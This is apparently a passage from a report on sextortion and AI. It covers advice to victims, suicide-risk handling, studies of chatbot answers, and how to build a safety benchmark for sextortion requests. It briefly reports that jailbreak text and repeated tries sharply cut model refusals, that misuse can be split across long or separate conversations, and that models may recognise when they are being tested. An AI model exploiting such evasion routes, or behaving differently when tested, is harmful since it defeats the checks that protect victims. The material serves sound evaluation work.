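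Later, a victim who has a copy of the image can use hash matching, and one threatened with a fake may want to tell friends that it is false. Victims don't need to do either before they stop paying and tell somebody.

A model therefore shouldn't try to work out whether the image is real before it helps, because it usually can't know. Asking a boy what he sent, and to whom, can also sound like an accusation if he is already ashamed. If the model wrongly tells a girl that the threat is probably a bluff, she may be alone and unprepared when a picture reaches her class.

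The model should never ask to see the picture. If the victim is a child, the picture may be illegal to share, and an upload could set off the provider's detection system, leading to a ban and a report against the victim.

Mass e-mails are a partial exception. When the message matches a well-known spam campaign, the model should tell the recipient, because knowing this can end their fear. It can still advise against paying, in case the match is wrong.

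### Signs of suicide risk

A model shouldn't look only for a history of depression, since most of the boys who died had none that anyone knew of. The warning signs may appear in the conversation itself, where a victim may say that life is over, that nobody would miss them or that they can't face the next day, and may name a time. In some of the chats in Coffren's testimony, victims made statements like these and the offenders kept demanding money. In other cases the offender urges self-harm.

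When a person shows signs of suicide risk, the advice on evidence and reporting can wait. The model should ask plainly whether they are thinking about suicide and urge them to go to someone nearby. It should give the local emergency number or a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and tell them that the threat will pass and that other people have come through it.

OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and directs people to emergency help in the most serious cases. If a parent and teenager have linked accounts, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company saying that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That protects people who might otherwise say nothing, but it may also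 mean that nobody knows when an adult who lives alone is at risk.

Twelve states have passed laws on chatbots that hold ongoing conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes crisis-intervention protocols as a common theme of these laws. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

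### Where young people look for help

In late 2025 Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among those who reported a sexual interaction online, 87% used online tools afterwards, while only 46% sought offline support from someone such as a parent or friend. One in five told nobody. The online tools were mostly blocking and reporting functions, so the finding doesn't show that children prefer chatbots to people.

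Some children do ask chatbots for advice, though. Of those who had had an online sexual interaction, 15% sought advice from an AI tool, compared with 7% of those who had been bullied or had another uncomfortable experience online. About a quarter of the children surveyed had had an online sexual interaction, so the 15% is only around 40 children. The survey's category of online sexual interactions also includes requests for nudes and sexual messages that involved no threat. So the 15% is a poor estimate of how many sextortion victims ask AI tools for advice.

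Shame is part of why victims keep quiet. Thorn found that fear of judgement grew in 2025 as a reason for not seeking support, and that children aged 9 to 12 had become less likely since 2020 to ask for help offline. Children may find it easier to tell a chatbot because it can't look shocked. The chatbot can then help them plan what to say to a parent.

A model can also help write the report. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers trying to report non-consensual pornography froze in front of the blank page, even though they were only pretending to be victims. A model could ask for the dates, usernames and demands one at a time and turn the answers into a draft. It should leave gaps where the victim doesn't remember, because an invented detail could weaken a real case.

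### How chatbots answer victims

Studies of chatbots have mostly tested questions about stalking and abusive partners, so they offer only indirect evidence about sextortion.

For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues took 50 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025 they put each question to five chatbots, including Ruth and HopeChat, which were made for survivors of domestic violence. Two researchers compared the 250 answers with reference answers drawn from official and specialist guidance. They labelled an answer "damaging" if any of its advice could increase the danger or destroy evidence, even if the rest was sound.

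Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, had experts judge four older chatbots' answers to 193 questions about abuse by intimate partners. Some of the questions seemed to come from abusers. The chatbots had instructions to put survivors' safety first. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) scored how often models urged people in distress to seek help. One of its test messages was written as if by a pupil whose teacher wanted nude pictures.

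| Study | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tabassum and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth, HopeChat | 16.8% of answers fully supported, 44.8% partly supported, 19.6% damaging |
| Prakash and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth, Aimee | 81% of answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete; 60% lacked critical safety warnings |
| *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Grok 3 | Encouragement to seek help: 1.0 for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 0.83 for DeepSeek, lower for Llama and Grok 3 |

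The mistakes were often ordinary security advice that didn't suit the person's situation. Claude, GPT and Ruth suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact. In the older study, one model recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, but a VPN hides a user's internet address and wouldn't remove the spyware.

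The "damaging" label is probably too strict for some sextortion cases, because it covers advice to block an abuser immediately, and blocking a stranger overseas is much less risky than blocking a former husband. The person threatened still needs to save the evidence before blocking anyone.

Chatbots weren't clearly worse than the alternatives. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging advice in 17.3% of relevant web pages and 13.3% of relevant Reddit threads. These figures leave out irrelevant results, while the chatbot figure includes every answer, so they aren't strictly comparable. HopeChat, a specialised chatbot, gave fully or partly supported answers to only 24% of the questions, against 64% to 80% for the three general models.

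Only Gemini gave steps a victim could follow when asked about manipulated images, the category closest to sextortion with fakes. But such images appeared in only 1.2% of the forum's posts, so the sample of 50 questions probably contained just one or two about them. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Most chatbot answers in the stalking study also offered no specific support, and the resources that did appear were often just information pages rather than services that could help. This is a serious gap for sextortion victims, because the advice depends on telling someone. Providers could fix it fairly easily by keeping a current list of tip lines and crisis services for each country.

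Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 people who had experienced abuse through technology, and some found the answers overwhelmingly long or hard to follow. A teenager who is receiving a new threat every minute needs the first two steps in a few lines. The model can explain the rest once the teenager has stopped replying to the offender.

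## Testing models against documented cases

A provider has to test its rules on sextortion to know whether they work. General safety tests can provide some evidence about blackmail and harassment, but three well-known ones have no category for sextortion. The provider would have to build its own test, and the documented cases are enough to start with.

### What existing tests cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests that lets researchers compare models. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents, meaning models that can use tools such as e-mail and web search. It has ten harmful tasks in each of 11 categories, including harassment and sexual content. The published task closest to sextortion, which is to frighten an invented man with messages and post his address, involves a threat but no demand.

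Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%, but Claude's rate fell to 16.7% when the researchers added a standard text designed to get around safeguards. Those models are now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models behave.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the subject, because one of its 44 categories covers threats and blackmail. That category contains ten requests, and the published example asks for an anonymous death threat. The benchmark leaves out most ambiguous requests, so a former partner's hint about old photos probably wouldn't have qualified. The 24 models tested fulfilled between 6% and 90% of the harmful requests. The benchmark may no longer distinguish between the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for it, also titled *SORRY-Bench*, lists it as saturated, and eight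 of the 31 models in the catalogue's sample had responded in the same way to every item.

The largest of the three is *AILuminate* (2025), from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. It covers 12 hazard categories with more than 24,000 prompts, half of them private, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. According to the AI Alliance's summary, the category for sex-related crimes includes sharing intimate content without consent. An earlier version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), put sex-related crimes against under-18s in a separate category for child sexual exploitation.

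Under a scheme like this, a request to blackmail a man over a nude could count as a nonviolent crime, a sex-related crime or a breach of privacy, and the same request about a boy could count as child exploitation. Even if the 24,000 prompts include many such requests, the scheme would spread their results across several categories. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, have a similar weakness when they give one score for a broad area such as harassment or child safety.

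None of the three benchmarks gives a separate score for threat-only cases. They mainly test what models refuse, while the studies of chatbots' advice on stalking and partner abuse tested how well models help. A sextortion test should measure both refusal and help on the same cases, because a model can easily do well on one by doing badly on the other.

### Coding the cases

The first job is to describe every documented case in the same way. Six fields are enough for most purposes.

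| Field | Values | Where coders will have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | Real image, synthetic intimate image, claimed image, threat to create, unknown | One in ten victims in Thorn's 2025 survey weren't sure how the offender got the image |
| Demand | Money, sexual images or acts, contact or a relationship, other | Wolbers and colleagues found that 9.6% of victims faced demands for both money and intimate material |
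| Relationship | Known offline, known only online | Of the victims in Thorn's survey who knew the offender only online, 22% still called him a friend or someone from school |
| Age group | Under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, adult | The offender may be young too: 38% of Thorn's victims thought he was a minor |
| Language | The language of the request and that of the message | News reports often leave it out |
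| Stage | Contact, getting a lever, threat, reply to the victim, aftermath | Short accounts often run the stages together |

Lincoln's case is easy to code. The offender used a synthetic image to demand money, and Lincoln was an adult who knew the offender only online. The e-mails to officials in Singapore are harder to code because the sender claimed to have a video and attached a fake screenshot as proof. Coders should record what the offender claimed to have separately from what he had, or they will have to choose between two correct answers.

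Zara's case is not sextortion because her friend demanded nothing, but it still belongs in the test. The provider can keep such cases in a small separate set so that they don't change the sextortion scores.

Two people should code each case without seeing the other's answers, and the provider should publish how often they agreed. Frequent disagreement about the lever would make comparisons between levers unreliable.

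Some combinations will have no documented case. For example, a former partner could plausibly threaten to create an image unless he gets money, but the published accounts may not include such a threat. The provider can fill the gap by changing one field of a real case and labelling the result as constructed. It can then check whether the model does worse on constructed cases than on documented ones.

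### From a case to a test item

Turning a coded case into something a model can answer takes five steps:

1. Choose a stage at which the offender could have used a model, such as translating the demand or answering a victim who pleads for time.
2. Write the request that a user would make at that stage, in neutral terms. Leave out real names, platforms, sums of money and any sexual description.
3. Write several wordings, some short and blunt, some long and polite, some misspelt, and some in other languages.
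4. Write legitimate requests based on the same facts, from a victim, a parent, a moderator and a novelist.
5. Ask a specialist to confirm what a good answer would be before any model sees the item.

The fourth step follows Andriushchenko and colleagues, who paired each harmful task with a harmless one. In their stalking example, though, the harmless task asks for supportive messages, so the word "threatening" alone could be enough for a model to tell the two apart. The pairs in a sextortion test should share as many words as possible. For example, an offender and a victim can both paste in the same threat and differ only in what they want done with it.

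The third step also needs care. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and several languages, and found that the changes could noticeably alter how often models refused. Machine translation won't always produce something an offender would write. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons had the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes for its benchmark, partly because the usual suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the subject.

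A sextortion test can include hints and other ambiguous requests if the specialist decides beforehand which answers are acceptable. When the former partner wants to mention old photos, a model would pass if it asked about them or left them out, and fail if it wrote the hint without asking.

The test for an image model uses ordinary photos of adults who have agreed to take part. The harmful request is to sexualise the picture, and the legitimate ones are to change a coat, remove a stranger from the background or add an absent relative. The blackmailer's lever matters less here because it is rarely clear from such requests.

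### Four scores

| Score | What it measures | Which items it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | How often the model gives an offender something he could use | Harmful requests |
| Over-refusal | How often the model turns away someone with a good reason to ask | Legitimate requests |
| Recognition | How often the model correctly identifies a threat, or correctly finds none | Messages that a victim, parent or moderator asks about |
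| Quality of help | Whether the advice is safe, correct and usable | Requests from victims and parents |

To test for harmful help, the provider can use a rule from Xie and colleagues. They count a reply as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. By this rule, a model fails if it says blackmail is wrong and then writes the threat, while a reply that sounds willing but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

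Over-refusal should include replies that technically answer but are no use, such as a paragraph about the harm blackmail does when a novelist asks for a blackmail scene.

A test of whether a model recognizes sextortion should include some messages that look like threats but aren't sextortion, such as a firm letter about an unpaid bill or a woman's warning that she will report a colleague's unwanted picture. Without these, a model that called everything sextortion would get a perfect score. The provider should report missed threats and false alarms separately, and check whether the model misses more threats when no image exists. The test is meant to find mistakes such as telling a frightened man he has nothing to worry about because no picture is attached.

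Specialists can score each answer against a checklist that covers the standard advice, signs of suicide risk and local sources of help. They should count dangerous advice separately, because an answer could score 90% even if it told a woman to confront her violent former husband, which could get her hurt.

The scores are most informative when read together, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for avoiding harmful help but fails every victim who asks it for advice.

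### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. Suppose a provider tests four levers, three demands (money, sexual images or acts, and contact or a relationship) and two relationships (known offline and known only online). That makes 24 combinations, or cells, and ten wordings of each give 240 harmful requests.

The model fails in none of the 240 tries, but its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.25%. If it failed a share *p* of all such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 240 independent tries would be (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.25%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same figure by dividing 3 by the number of tries: 3 ÷ 240 = 1.25%. At that rate, 10,000 requests from offenders would produce about 125 usable answers.

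The limit rises quickly for smaller groups:

| Group of requests, no failures | Number | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 240 | 1.25% |
| Threat-only requests | 120 | 2.5% |
| One lever | 60 | 5% |
| One cell | 10 | About 26% |

The last row uses the exact formula because the shortcut is too rough for ten tries. That row also applies to a benchmark category with only ten requests, such as the one for threats and blackmail in *SORRY-Bench*. A model could refuse all ten and still comply with a quarter of similar requests.

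Even these limits are optimistic, because they depend on the ten wordings in a cell being independent. If the model always treats the ten the same way, the provider has run only 24 independent tries, and the limit for the whole test is about 12%. The provider learns more from different cases than from extra wordings of one case. To show that the failure rate for each lever is below 1%, the provider would need about 300 independent requests per lever, or 1,200 in all.

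Now suppose a different model fails 10% of threat-only requests and 1% of the others. Its overall score depends on how many threat-only requests the test contains:

| Share of threat-only requests | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% | 4.6% |
| 50%, as in the 240-request test | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% | 5.5% |

The mix of levers in a test can even change which model looks safer. A rival that fails 3% of requests for every lever would look worse than this model if 10% of the test requests were threat-only, and better if 40% were. The two would tie at about 22%. The provider should therefore report failures by lever and, if it also gives a total, publish the mix used to calculate it.

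An average can also hide over-refusal. Suppose each harmful request has four legitimate counterparts, 960 in all, and the model refuses only 48 of them, or 5%. If all 48 were among the 240 requests written for victims, the model refused one in five of the victims' requests.

### Nobody knows the real mix

A test can't weight the levers by how common they are, because the available sources each reach different people. Wolbers and colleagues note that boys made up 90% to 100% of the cases in several studies of tip-line reports, while girls were 77% to 91% of the victims in several victim surveys. A test modelled on tip-line reports would mostly contain strangers who want money from boys, and few former partners.

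The way researchers ask also changes the answers. Thorn asked young people nearly the same question in two surveys about a year apart. In the 2023 survey, 6% of those aged 9 to 17 reported experiencing sextortion, and in the later one 20% of those aged 13 to 17 did. Thorn thinks the crime has grown, but notes that the question came at the end of the first survey and near the start of the second, which may have affected the answers. Flynn and colleagues tried to match interviewers and participants by gender because, in their earlier research, men who had harmed others told male interviewers more.

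The available figures on levers aren't precise enough to settle the example above. The closest is Thorn's 23% for someone else's nude passed off as the victim's, which is almost exactly the value at which the two invented models tie. That figure isn't a share of cases, because victims could choose several answers, and it leaves out threats to create an image.

The mix of victims' experiences would be the wrong weight for test cases, because a model only handles requests from offenders who ask it for help. A former partner who needs one careful message may be more likely to ask than a spammer who already has a working script. A provider could estimate the mix of requests from its logs, but those contain only the cases its systems detected, and the systems probably detect explicit threats more often than hints. Equal numbers of cases for each lever are a reasonable starting point, provided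 that nobody reads the total as an estimate of real-world harm.

### Long conversations and repeated tries

Single-message tests miss much of how sextortion works. Wolbers and colleagues found that 28.6% of victims received the first threat within three hours of contact, but 20.5% received it more than a month after contact. An offender who waits that long could ask a model for weeks of friendly messages before asking for anything that looked like blackmail.

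The benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues allows only one user message, which they list as one of its limitations. They also cite research finding that a model that resists misuse in one message doesn't necessarily resist it over several. A provider could run each case in three forms: with the harmful request as the opening message, with the same request after a long, innocent exchange, and with the work divided among separate conversations. The last form mainly tests the provider's account checks.

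The provider should also make each request more than once, because models don't always give the same answer. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran tasks five times with the text that gets around safeguards and kept the best attempt, GPT-4o's score for completing harmful tasks rose from 70.7% to 83.7%. In the invented example, an offender whose request succeeds 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. The share of offenders who get help can therefore be much higher than the share of requests that succeed.

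Models that can send messages should also be tested with the tools they use to send them. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their tasks to need only a written answer, and GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these, compared with 50% of the versions that required tools. A provider that tests only chat replies may therefore overestimate how often its agent will refuse. The study used imitation tools that record what the agent tries to send without sending anything, and a sextortion test should do the same.

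### Keeping the items out of training

Public test items can end up in the data companies use to train models, and a model may then pass because it has seen the questions. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30% of their tasks private and ran them only on a service that didn't share the text with the models' developers.

A second reason for secrecy is that a public file of realistic requests and failed answers would be a collection of sextortion scripts. The provider could publish the coding scheme, the scoring rules and the legitimate requests, and keep the harmful requests and all failed answers private. Outsiders would have to trust the private part without seeing it, so it would be better if an independent organisation held it and ran the test on several companies' models.

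A model can notice that it is being tested even if the test is kept secret. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so a good score may not reflect how a model treats real users. Neutral wording makes tests easier to recognize, because real users mention names, make typing errors and wander off the subject. Test writers can put back invented details like these. If its privacy rules allow, the provider can also compare the results with a sample of real conversations that its systems flagged.

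### Who should do the scoring

People can't read every answer if each of 1,200 requests runs several times in several languages, so another model will have to score some of them. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements and found that small models trained on them agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models whose failure rates are far apart, but not for measuring rare failures. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the scoring model catches every failure but also marks 2% of proper refusals as failures. The measured failure rate would be about 3%, and about two thirds of the reported failures would be proper refusals. People should therefore check every answer that the scoring model marks as a failure, along with a random sample of the rest.

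Asking the scoring model narrow questions also helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a model to judge only small parts of an answer, and fixed rules for most of the rest. For sextortion, the scoring model could look separately for the lever, the demand and the condition linking them. A person can then check each judgment quickly.

Specialists matter most for scoring hints and advice. A helpline worker may catch unsafe advice that sounds sensible, and a domestic violence adviser may see a threat in a sentence that looks affectionate to everyone else. Two specialists should score each of these answers separately. If they often disagree about an item, the provider should leave it out of the total and publish the disagreement, because a model can't reliably get an item right when experts disagree about the answer.

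### Protecting the victims

The people in these cases never agreed to become test material, even if newspapers published their names. The provider should build test items from patterns that occur in several cases and change details such as ages, jobs and the order of events. It should leave out anything that would identify a family, as well as the particulars of cases that ended in suicide. It doesn't need victims' real messages and should not paste them into any model without the victims' permission.

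Anyone who collects new accounts from victims can follow Thorn's precautions. Thorn kept responses anonymous, required a caregiver's consent for minors, and showed sources of help beside every question. Clinicians reviewed the final survey. Flynn and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee. The specialists who read hundreds of threats and accounts of self-harm also need breaks and support.

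### Sexual images of minors

A provider can't test an image model by asking it for child abuse material, because if the model complies, the tester has made such an image. US federal law covers computer-made pictures that look real and pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and as of late 2025 it had no exemption for people testing AI systems. In England and Wales, making an indecent image of a child is an offence even if software produced it.

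In November 2025 the UK government announced plans for an exception that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, including the IWF, to test whether models can produce such images. It proposed the change as an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The exception doesn't cover companies or universities that test without authorisation, and it offers no protection from the laws of other countries.

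Most of the sextortion test doesn't need these images. The test of a conversational model can use only text that describes nothing sexual. Its cases can include victims under 18, because all four scores depend on the threat and the advice.

Image models are harder to test without breaking the law. A provider can check whether its model refuses to sexualise photos of consenting adults. It can also check whether its systems recognise a fully clothed child in an ordinary photo, without asking for any edit. Good results on both tests are encouraging, but they don't prove that the safeguards would hold if someone asked for a sexual image of that child.

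The training data offer further evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model can learn ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults separately and then combine them, so removing abuse images from the training data isn't enough by itself. They also cite research showing that careful selection of training data can prevent unwanted abilities and make a model harder to retrain for abuse. A provider can document what it removed and let outsiders audit the process without producing new images. Authorised testers would still have to check whether the finished model makes abuse images.
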